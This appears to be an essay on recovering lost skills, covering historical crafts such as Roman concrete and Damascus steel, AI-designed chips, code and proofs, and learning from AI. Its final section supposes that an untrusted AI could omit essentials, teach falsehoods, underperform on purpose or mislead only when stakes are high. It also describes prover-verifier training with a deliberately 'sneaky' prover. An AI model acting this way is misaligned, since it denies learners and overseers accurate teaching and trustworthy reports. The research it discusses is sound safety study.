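However, Piailug was Micronesian and had never sailed to Tahiti before, and Thompson worked out much of his method by watching the sky and practising in a planetarium. The Hawaiians therefore combined a neighbour's craft with some reinvention to regain the ability to find a distant island without instruments. No Hawaiian navigator from 1300 left a description detailed enough to show how closely the new method matched the original. The canoe was partly plywood and fibreglass.

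### Roman concrete

Roman builders mixed lime with pozzolan, a volcanic ash, to make a mortar that set hard even under water. How long Europe went without it depends on what counts as having the technique. isurv's *Historic concrete structures* says that concrete and water-resistant limes died out with the fall of Rome and returned when the engineer John Smeaton, commissioned in 1756 to build a lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks off England, experimented with mortars and settled on equal parts of Welsh lime and Italian pozzolan. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, dates the rediscovery to the early 1500s, when an Italian builder, Fra Giocondo, tried out the ancient recipe. According to *Sustainable Mortars for Application in the Cultural Heritage Field*, the strong Roman mortar lasted until the Middle Ages, which would mean the gap began later.

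The recipe for Roman concrete was never lost. The Roman architect Vitruvius described it in the first century BCE, and monks were copying his book by about 800. A scholar found a complete copy in a Swiss monastery in 1414, but Giocondo didn't try the recipe until about a century later. Medieval builders had little need for harbour piers and giant vaults, and much of Europe had no volcanic ash nearby. Smeaton went further than Vitruvius by showing in experiments that limestone containing clay makes a lime that sets under water without ash. This was reinvention, though he knew from Roman buildings that such a mortar was possible.

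By then people could again make concrete that did the same job, but they may still have misunderstood how the Romans made theirs. Vitruvius appears to say that builders first slaked the lime, letting burnt limestone (quicklime) react with water before they mixed in the ash. Masic, Seymour and Maragh (2023), in *Hot mixing*, argued from the white lumps of lime common in Roman concrete that builders had instead mixed quicklime directly with the ash and water. Others had put the lumps down to careless mixing. Quicklime's reaction with water gives off so much heat that parts of the mixture can exceed 200°C, and it leaves lumps of lime that never fully dissolve. When a crack later lets water in, the water dissolves some of this lime, which crystallises again and fills the crack.

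Researchers tested whether lime lumps could heal cracks in Roman concrete. They made hot-mixed concrete containing the lumps, cracked it and ran water through the crack. The flow stopped within two weeks according to MIT News, or after 30 days according to the American Ceramic Society. A sample without the lumps never sealed. The test showed that lime lumps can heal a crack, but not that Roman builders put them there deliberately.

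Better evidence came from a house in Pompeii where builders were at work when Vesuvius erupted in 79 CE. *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology* (Vaserman, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes tools, stacked tiles and a heap of dry material that still bore the imprint of a shovel. The heap contained grains of quicklime several millimetres across, already mixed with pozzolan but not yet with water. Its composition closely matched that of an unfinished wall, as well as finished walls and repairs nearby. The site also contained broken jars of lime, but Vaserman and colleagues think builders slaked lime in such jars only in small amounts, for decoration and floors.

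So at least one crew departed from Vitruvius's manual, the best surviving one on their trade. He wrote about a century earlier, and practice may have changed in between, or he may have left out what every builder knew. Either way, readers who followed him closely for centuries would have missed a step, which came to light only because a site was preserved by accident.

As Live Science points out, it is hard to tell how widespread hot mixing was. Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, examined concrete from a latrine at the emperor Hadrian's villa near Rome and found no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. They attribute the concrete's lumps of lime to uneven burning and incomplete slaking, and much of its strength to carbon dioxide from the air, which slowly turned the lime into calcite. This doesn't refute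 the Pompeii finding, since the villa is a different site from the following century. Nearly all the lime in the latrine's concrete has turned to calcite, so Zhu and colleagues can't tell whether the builders added it as quicklime or slaked lime. But if they are right about the calcite, Roman concrete lasted partly because it strengthened over time, which no builder could reproduce by following the recipe.

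The full Roman technique for making concrete is still in dispute some 1,500 years after the empire fell in the west, largely because a substitute removed any urgency to recover it. Engineers have used Portland cement since the nineteenth century, and modern concrete reinforced with steel can do things that Roman concrete can't.

### Swords and cloth

Damascus blades had a wavy surface pattern that European collectors prized. Smiths in the Middle East forged them from wootz, a high-carbon steel made mainly in India. They stopped making the best blades around 1750 and the rest by the early nineteenth century. European scientists, including Michael Faraday, soon tried to copy them.

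In the 1990s the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray made blades that closely resembled old Damascus steel blades, on the surface and under a microscope. They had cut up several museum blades to examine them. They concluded that the pattern depends on traces of elements such as vanadium, and that less than 0.01 per cent can be enough. They suggested that the craft may have died because smiths began to receive steel from ore without these traces. The smiths' usual procedure would then have failed, and they would have had no way to find out why.

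This closely resembles the case of Fogbank, a warhead material whose makers also depended on an impurity they didn't know about. The blades helped Verhoeven and Pendray in a way that even a smith's complete instructions would not have. But producing a matching blade doesn't prove that they used the original smiths' method. Oleg Sherby and Jeffrey Wadsworth at Stanford had reported patterned blades made by a different process around 1980, and the two groups disagreed about whose result was genuine.

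People lost both the skill of making Dhaka muslin, an extremely fine cotton cloth from Bengal, and the plant it was made from. Its makers lost their customers during the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, under British rule and in competition with machine-made cloth, and farmers stopped growing the local cotton it required. In the 2010s, researchers in Bangladesh searched for the plant by comparing living cotton with old specimens. Spinners then had to learn to handle its short fibres and easily broken thread, with some help from weavers who still made jamdani, a related patterned cloth. The first new saris appeared around 2020, but their thread was much coarser than the finest historical thread is said to have been.

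### Writing and fire

In Mycenaean Greece, scribes kept palace accounts in a script called Linear B, which had about 90 signs for syllables and many more for goods such as oil and sheep. When the palaces fell around 1200 BCE, there were no more accounts to keep, and the script vanished. The next surviving Greek writing on the mainland dates from the eighth century BCE.

The Greeks regained writing by borrowing from the Phoenicians, a trading people from what is now Lebanon, rather than by reinventing it unaided. They took the Phoenician letters and used some of the spare ones for vowels. The new system was easier to learn, and its earliest examples include lines of verse scratched on pots, so writing had spread beyond accounting. A substitute can therefore be harder to lose than the original, because more people have a use for it. Nobody could read Linear B again until Michael Ventris deciphered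 it in 1952, more than 3,000 years after the last scribes used it.

The Byzantines appear never to have recovered Greek fire, a burning liquid they sprayed at enemy ships from the 670s onwards. They guarded the secret closely and seem to have divided it among different people. There is no sign that they used it even when crusaders captured Constantinople in 1204. Nobody knows exactly when or why they lost it, but the historian John Haldon has suggested that the empire had lost access to its oil supplies. In 2002, he and his colleagues built a working flamethrower that used heated crude oil.

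His machine worked, but without a recipe or a surviving sample nobody can confirm that it was the same weapon. Gunpowder eventually made the question unimportant in practice, but it came too late for the defenders of 1204, when effective cannon were still more than a century away. Even if something better eventually replaces a lost technique, people may have neither in the meantime, which those who dismiss the loss tend to overlook.

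### Britain after Rome

Most of these societies lost one technique or a small group of them, but Britain in the fifth century appears to have lost many together. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins points out that even modest households in Roman Britain had used well-made pottery from distant workshops. After Roman rule ended around 410, potters stopped using the wheel, builders stopped working in brick and mortared stone, and new coins stopped arriving. In his view, the economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came.

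He blames the sophistication of the Roman economy. People had bought their pots and tiles from specialists, so they had few skills of their own to fall back on when war and insecurity cut the trade routes. The specialists couldn't carry on either. A potter who sells to a whole province needs roads, safe transport and customers with coins. Without them, he can't make a living from his skill and has no reason to train an apprentice, so the craft can end even though nobody has forgotten it. A society that depended on AI for most of its work could face the same two failures at once.

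Recovery was slow and uneven. People in England began striking coins again in the seventh century. Potters at Ipswich were using a slow, hand-turned wheel by about 700, but the fast wheel came back only in the late ninth century. Masonry returned with the Church. When the abbot Benedict Biscop founded a monastery at Wearmouth in 674, he sent to Gaul for masons who could build in what the monk Bede called the Roman manner. He later sent for glassmakers, who taught the English their craft. Both crafts had survived across the Channel, so the English could learn them quickly once someone was willing to pay. Ward-Perkins thinks that even in Italy, where far more had survived, tiled roofs may have taken up to a thousand years to become as common as they had been under Rome.

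Some archaeologists think this picture is too bleak. James Gerrard, in *The Ruin of Roman Britain* (2013), and Susan Oosthuizen, in *The Emergence of the English* (2019), emphasise how much of farming and rural life continued. They also rightly point out that archaeologists date Roman sites largely by coins and mass-produced pottery, so a house whose owners had neither is easy to overlook or to date too early. In 2020 the National Trust announced that a mosaic at Chedworth villa in Gloucestershire dated from after 424, by which time craftsmen were thought to have stopped laying mosaics.

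The two sides are partly talking about different things. Farmers could keep ploughing the same fields while the pottery industry collapsed, and a single mosaic shows that somebody still had the skill but doesn't show that there was a trade in mosaics. Even the sceptics don't find wheel-made pottery in everyday use in sixth-century England. The skills that vanished needed a market, unlike those that survived best, which a household could practise for itself.

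### The losses nobody recorded

Historians know about Damascus steel because collectors kept the blades, and about Roman concrete because the Pantheon is still standing. Techniques that left no object, text or reputation are missing from lists of lost arts, which is a form of survivorship bias. Ways of working with wood, cloth, plants or the voice must be missing most often, since they leave little behind. People also need objects and texts to recover a technique, so the losses historians can see are the ones with the best chance of recovery. The share of lost techniques that people regained is probably much lower than the table suggests.

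The bias affects the length of the gaps in the opposite direction. If a village lost its only potter and relearned the craft from the next village a year later, nobody wrote it down. Only long and puzzling losses become famous, so the typical gap may have been far shorter than those in the table. The record may be missing both many quick recoveries and many permanent losses, so nobody can use these cases to work out the odds of recovering a skill.

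Survival also biases comparisons of quality. The Roman concrete that scientists admire is the concrete that didn't crumble, and they have no samples from the buildings that fell down within 50 years. Comparing it with the average modern pavement therefore compares the best Roman concrete with ordinary modern concrete.

The pattern in how these skills were recovered is more reliable than the dates. Before the eighteenth century, almost everyone in these cases who regained a skill learned it from people who had it, as the Greeks did from the Phoenicians and the English from the masons of Gaul. The main exception is Giocondo, who worked from a book but was already an experienced builder. Recovery from objects alone came later and relied on microscopes, chemical analysis and DNA. A society that had handed over its chemistry and materials science to AI along with its crafts would learn very little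 from old blades in a museum.

Modern scientists have also been better at explaining old techniques than at reviving the trades that used them. Verhoeven and Pendray made excellent blades, but swordsmiths no longer supply armies. Builders still overwhelmingly use ordinary cement, although the researchers who tested hot mixing were working to sell their concrete in 2023 and so have an interest in its success. Spinners in Bangladesh can make a few muslin saris at great expense, whereas their predecessors supplied courts across Asia and Europe. Failing to revive a trade would matter in surgery or water treatment, though it hardly does for swords and saris.

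## Can people come to understand systems that AI designed and no human ever understood?

The people who revived old crafts knew that somebody had once mastered them. If an AI system designs a circuit, program or proof that no person has ever understood, there is no earlier understanding to recover. No retired expert can explain it, and no manual records the designer's reasons. To understand it, people have to discover how it works, as biologists do with a cell.

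Everyone learning such a system would start as a beginner and need the full learning time, *L*. Hospitals know *L* for surgery because they train surgeons, but nobody knows *L* for a design that no person has ever learned, so the time is hard to estimate. Some designs may be too complicated for anyone to learn.

As long as the system still runs, investigators can copy it, switch off parts of it and see what changes, an advantage that the metallurgists who cut up Damascus blades did not have.

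### Circuits that no engineer drew

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, let a computer evolve a circuit instead of designing one himself. He describes the experiment in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used part of a reconfigurable chip, on which a file of settings determines how 100 small cells connect to each other. Software loaded many settings onto the real chip and scored how well each made it tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It then bred new settings from the best ones, with some random changes. After thousands of generations the chip could tell the tones apart without a clock, the regular signal an engineer would normally use to time the tones.

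The circuit used fewer than 40 of the cells. Five of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit didn't work properly without the parts that looked unnecessary, as Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) also describes. Engineers who design digital circuits treat each component as a switch that is either on or off, and ignore what happens in between. Thompson's software had no such rule, so it could use any electrical quirk of that particular chip. As a result, the circuit worked less well on a different part of the same chip, and Thompson could vouch for it only over the temperature range in which it had evolved.

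Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later tried to find out how it worked. By 1999 they could explain what several parts did, but not how the circuit measured the length of a pulse. The circuit was tiny, and its creator had every tool he needed to examine it.

More recently, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has used AI to design the radio chips that phones, radar and satellites need. Engineers usually build these chips from regular, symmetrical shapes that they know how to adjust. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the AI produced designs within hours that would have taken people weeks. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* summarises an article in which Sengupta compares one layout to a QR code, and reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth,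 power and efficiency. Sengupta told The Engineer that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

These chips obey well-known laws of electromagnetism, so engineers can simulate any layout before they build it and measure the finished chip. But they don't know the reasons behind the design, such as which corner of the pattern matters and what to change if the next phone uses a different frequency. At present they would go back to the AI for a new design. Sengupta is now leading a programme worth nearly $10 million to automate more of this work, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). People still design radio chips by hand, but there may be less reason to train new designers.

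### A million lines of code in eleven days

Anthropic says that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026. This is the company's report about its own product, and it doesn't measure how well anyone understands the code.

One large project gives a better idea of what understanding might involve. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Sumner, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and after 11 days he merged a change that added more than a million lines. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

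No one could review that much code line by line in the time available. Sumner had other copies of Claude look for faults, checked that they were catching real ones, and read a lot of the code himself alongside the original. He also relied on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. By July the new code was running on millions of devices, according to Willison (2026).

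Sumner kept the old structure so that his team could maintain the result. He says anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code, which is plausible because the two look very similar. But the similarity also hid mistakes. He lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check that the Zig version always ran. Rust leaves checks of that kind out of the finished program, so the instruction was left out too.

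Bun is therefore a relatively easy case. People had written the original program and knew what each part was for, and most of that knowledge carried over. If AI writes both a program and its tests from scratch, people have no original to compare it with and no independent standard for what it should do. Bun may move closer to this harder case, since the team plans to rewrite it gradually in a more natural style for Rust.

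No 2026 study seems to have measured how well developers understand large programs that AI agents wrote. Engineers with an AI assistant did badly on questions about diagnosing errors in the Anthropic trial, which is discouraging, but the trial tested what they learned from one small task. Such a study would not be hard to do. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) describes studying program understanding in the 1980s by analysing what programmers said aloud while they maintained software. Researchers could also give developers one fault to find in code written by AI and another in code written by people, and compare how long each takes to find.

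### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics is the field where AI has gone furthest in producing results that experts can't follow. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, almost all by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said it "would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

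Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a short program called the kernel to check each one against basic rules of logic. The share of results with a complete Lean proof was 42% according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, and about a third according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

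A successful check shows that a conclusion, exactly as written in Lean, follows from the axioms. People still have to make sure it is the conclusion they care about. Sometimes that is fairly easy, as with one of OpenAI's results about the Riemann zeta function, a formula that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Leech and colleagues point out that the result's statement in Lean takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for a trick.

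The check also doesn't verify the paper that comes with the code. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids, in both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the code is correct might therefore have studied the wrong argument.

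Even a perfect match wouldn't give mathematicians what they most want from a proof, which is the idea that makes it work and could help with other problems. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That is a strict standard, since mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they haven't read, though somebody else had read those proofs.

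### Twelve days with the Riemann Hypothesis

The best test so far of how quickly people can digest such a proof began on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about exactly where the important zeros of the zeta function lie. OpenAI's October result had ruled out part of the region where those zeros might lie. The new proof superseded that result less than seven weeks later, so mathematicians who had set out to understand the October paper had less reason to finish.

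Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, in 175,187 files. He acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics in it, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had finished checking the files by the next day. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that a second, independently written kernel also accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the second kernel matters because two programs written separately are unlikely to contain the same bug.

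Within about a day there was very good reason to believe the proof, but nobody understood it. Attempts to make it understandable quickly followed.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Length | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 20 November | About 17 million lines | Complete and machine-checked |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | Rests on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove |
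| Readable Lean version | 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Complete and machine-checked |
| Compact Lean version | 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Complete and machine-checked |
| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | A short paper | One essential bound is missing |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic made the two shorter Lean versions with Claude. They could cut the proof by more than 99% partly because Alpöge's code contained many unnecessary developments, which he admitted, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The length of an AI's work is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to understand. But a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, and the version Sernau's team meant people to read is four times as long as the compact one.

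People have made the most progress with the parts that resemble mathematics they already knew. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that lead from it to the conclusion. Rubinstein's guide explains how the hypothesis follows from an inequality of this kind, but takes the inequality from the Lean code. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation and says she has not derived the arithmetic bound it needs. Both explanations seem to have the same gap. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, try to cover everything, but AI wrote much of the text and nobody has fully reviewed them, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

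This is impressive progress for twelve days, and the remaining gap could close soon. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The problem had been famous for more than 150 years, leading experts dropped other work to study the proof, and a computer could check every attempt to simplify it. The 372 problems from October won't all get that attention. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers think just validating them could take years.

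A group can also understand something that no single member fully grasps. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine says no human had fully understood it. But people wrote every part of it, so each part made sense to someone. When the company Axiom Math translated the proof into Lean in 2026, it found 96 errors in 47 papers, all minor. Specialists could divide an AI's proof among themselves in the same way, as long as the field still trains specialists.

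### What chess and Go players learned

In board games, people have had longer to learn from machines that outplay them. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that people didn't have.

Researchers compared the activity inside the chess program AlphaZero when it considered a good line of play and a slightly worse one, and searched for patterns that consistently separated the two. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn it from example positions and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn the concepts these patterns represented. All four tried to solve some positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in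 them, and then did better on new positions that used the same concepts.

This is good evidence that a machine can hold knowledge that is new to people and that people can still learn, but much weaker evidence of how large the gains would be. The study had only four players and no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions in the second test. Solving positions in a study is also easier than using a new idea in a game. Most importantly, Schut and colleagues had already discarded the concepts that another program couldn't learn from examples. Their conclusion that this knowledge is "not beyond human grasp" therefore applies only to the concepts they kept, and the discarded ones might include the hardest.

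Go provides evidence from many more people. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and strong programs soon became available for anyone to train with. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choices. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

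It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from understanding. A player who memorises a program's opening moves will score well when a similar program is used to rate the moves, even without knowing why they are good. Shin and colleagues also couldn't compare professionals who had the programs with similar ones who didn't, and they say only that AI "may have" caused the change. Professionals got better, but they still lose to the best programs.

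In both games, the learners were already among the best players in the world. They could recognise what was odd about a machine's move because they knew what a strong human would have played. The same is true of the mathematicians working on the Riemann proof. If people had let AI play all their chess for fifty years, they would have to relearn ordinary human chess before they could begin to understand AlphaZero's play.

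### Understanding it, running it or replacing it

People who depend on a system that nobody understands may not need to understand it. They might only want to keep operating it safely, or to replace it with something simpler that they can maintain. These aims take different amounts of work and protect against different dangers.

To operate a system safely, people need to know how it behaves and where it stops working. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing how they act on the brain. They learned which doses were safe and had someone watch the patient throughout. Engineers can take much the same approach to an AI-designed radio chip by measuring it at every temperature and frequency where it will be used.

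This works less well when there are too many possible conditions to test. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, had played millions of games when researchers trained another program to look for its weaknesses and found a way to encircle its stones that it failed to detect. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, used this tactic to beat it in 14 out of 15 games. KataGo's wins against professionals had given little hint of such a basic flaw. Even when people can operate a system safely, they still depend on it. They can stop it when something looks wrong, but they can't repair it or adapt it to new conditions.

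People can avoid this problem by replacing the system with an older kind that people once understood. They then have to recover old knowledge rather than discover something new. For example, a country that can't understand its AI-designed radio chips can return to the symmetrical layouts that engineers drew by hand, which people once understood and recorded in textbooks. The rebuilding time *R* is then the time needed to relearn an old craft, and the earlier cases give some idea of how long that takes.

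A version that people can understand may lose whatever the AI's design did better, though sometimes nothing is lost. The compact proof of the Riemann Hypothesis establishes exactly the same theorems as the original, and Bun became slightly faster in translation even though Sumner kept its structure familiar. But in both cases people had an exact standard, so they could confirm that they had lost nothing. With the radio chips, they would give up the gains in bandwidth, power and efficiency.

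Nobody seems to have measured this loss for a recent AI-designed system, but there are figures for an older example from medicine. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Given one patient who died and one who survived, their best neural network rated the first at higher risk 86% of the time. A much simpler statistical formula did so 77% of the time. The researchers chose the formula anyway, and Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, explained why with his colleagues in 2015. A different model, which the researchers could read, had learned from the same data to treat asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and a hospital that followed it might have sent these patients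 home.

The researchers accepted 9 more wrong rankings in every 100 pairs in return for a model they could inspect. By 2015, Caruana and his colleagues had a new kind of model that doctors could read and that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones. A society could likewise install a worse system that it can maintain, then improve it later. But the improvement in these medical models took about twenty years of research by people who were still experts.

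Replacing an AI-designed system also requires an older method to go back to. People designed radio chips and diagnosed pneumonia long before AI did. But if AI develops a technology that people have never had in any form, such as a new way to control a fusion reactor, textbooks won't contain an older version. People would then have to understand the system, keep running it without understanding it, or give up what it provides.

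## Could people relearn from AI systems they do not trust?

When a field has no human experts left, the AI system that does the work may be the only available teacher. The Taiwanese engineers who trained Americans in Arizona wanted them to succeed. But people may want to take work back from AI because they have stopped trusting it. An AI they don't trust could leave out something essential, teach something false, or explain things in a way that keeps learners coming back for help. Models may also underperform on purpose, so a poor lesson doesn't prove that the system couldn't teach better. Noticing these problems may take expertise that the learners don't have yet.

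### How well do learners spot mistakes?

Learners already miss chatbots' unintentional mistakes. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, summarise earlier research in which people overlooked a chatbot's errors because they trusted it too much, had too much to take in or wanted quick results. Fluent answers can be most persuasive to the people who know least, according to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026).

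*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on statistics exams. Some mistakes were easy to spot and mainly wasted students' time. Others came with convincing explanations and could mislead students without their noticing. In eight cases, for example, the model treated an ordinal variable, whose values have a natural order, as a set of unordered categories. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), a chatbot repeatedly failed to correct faulty code and then told the student that nothing was wrong with it.

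Distrust doesn't have to stop people from learning, though. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 165 students could discuss physics with an AI "peer". The researchers told the students that the AI could be wrong on up to 40% of questions, but those who used it scored 10.5 percentage points higher on average in the final test. This AI wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and any physics textbook could have settled a disagreement.

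AI tutors can also be much more accurate than that. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages that an AI tutor drafted. But human experts supervised the tutor, and only people who know a subject can recognize the errors in a lesson.

### What can people check for themselves?

Without an expert, learners depend on whatever tests they can do themselves, and some kinds of knowledge are much easier to test than others.

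| What the AI teaches | How people can check it | Main weakness of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to weld | Make a joint and try to break it | Some cracks take years to appear |
| A theorem | Run the proof through a checker | The formal statement may not be the one people meant |
| A reactor's safety margin | Count accidents, or test the parts | Accidents are too rare to count |
| Strategic advice | See how things turn out | Nobody sees what would have happened otherwise |

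If people can quickly try what they have learned, the teacher's honesty matters much less. If an AI left out a vital detail about Collins's laser, the learner's laser wouldn't work, and the learner would know that something was missing, though not what. Most of the skills lost in earlier centuries could be tested this way. A kayak builder, for example, could see whether the kayak floated. But checking can take skill too, and the inspectors at Flamanville passed welds that turned out to be full of defects.

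Claims about rare events are much harder to check. Suppose an AI says that a reactor design will have a serious accident no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, people would need about three times that long without an accident, which is 30,000 years of operation, or 75 years for 400 reactors. Engineers can get an answer sooner by testing pumps, valves and steel separately and calculating the overall risk. But then they need a complete list of the things that can go wrong, and a dishonest AI could leave one out.

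Strategic advice may be almost impossible to check. A government that follows an AI's advice in a trade dispute sees one outcome and can't rerun the dispute. It could score the AI's past forecasts, but an AI could forecast honestly for years and mislead people only when the stakes were high.

People can test for dependence by switching the system off and seeing whether learners can still do the work, as Liu and colleagues did in their fraction experiment. A society that wanted its skills back would need to repeat this test throughout the training.

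### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can also train AI systems to give answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

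Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earns a reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution, which makes it harder to fool, and repeat the game.

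After several rounds, people given the same 45 seconds judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although only the small verifier had taken part in the training. They got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, whose mistakes had become subtler, but Kirchner and colleagues say this part of the study may have been flawed.

The method also depended on the gap in computing power between the two models. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work, though they may have chosen poor settings. People who had lost all their expertise in a field might be in the same position as the weakest verifier.

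Training a model to give checkable answers also made it less accurate, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid the tax by training one model to solve the problems and another to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9% right, compared with 22.3% for a model trained roughly in the original way. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so about 43% of the translated solutions had a wrong answer.

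Both methods need training problems with known answers. Old textbooks could supply them for a lost field, but not for anything AI had discovered since. Learners who can confirm that a solution is right may still be unable to produce one. The sneaky model might help, because *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* recommends showing students work that is subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason, so that they learn when to rely on it.

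### Setting one AI against another

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The learner then hears from two systems, each with an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. After reading a debate between two copies of the same model, participants chose the right answer 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer made no significant difference. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly found that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about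 COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser slightly reduced it.

This is some of the best evidence that debate helps people, but guessing would have been right half the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, which is still far too low for training a surgeon.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had read to a related question. Participants got 58.4% of these questions right, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, because this score is so close to the 57.6%, but the experiment was too small to show it. People need this kind of transfer if they want to learn a subject and not just settle one question.

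People might prefer to leave the judging to a weaker AI that they trust more. In the same study, debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered another's from 72.3% to 47.5%, so relying on such a judge would be risky without a way to check it.

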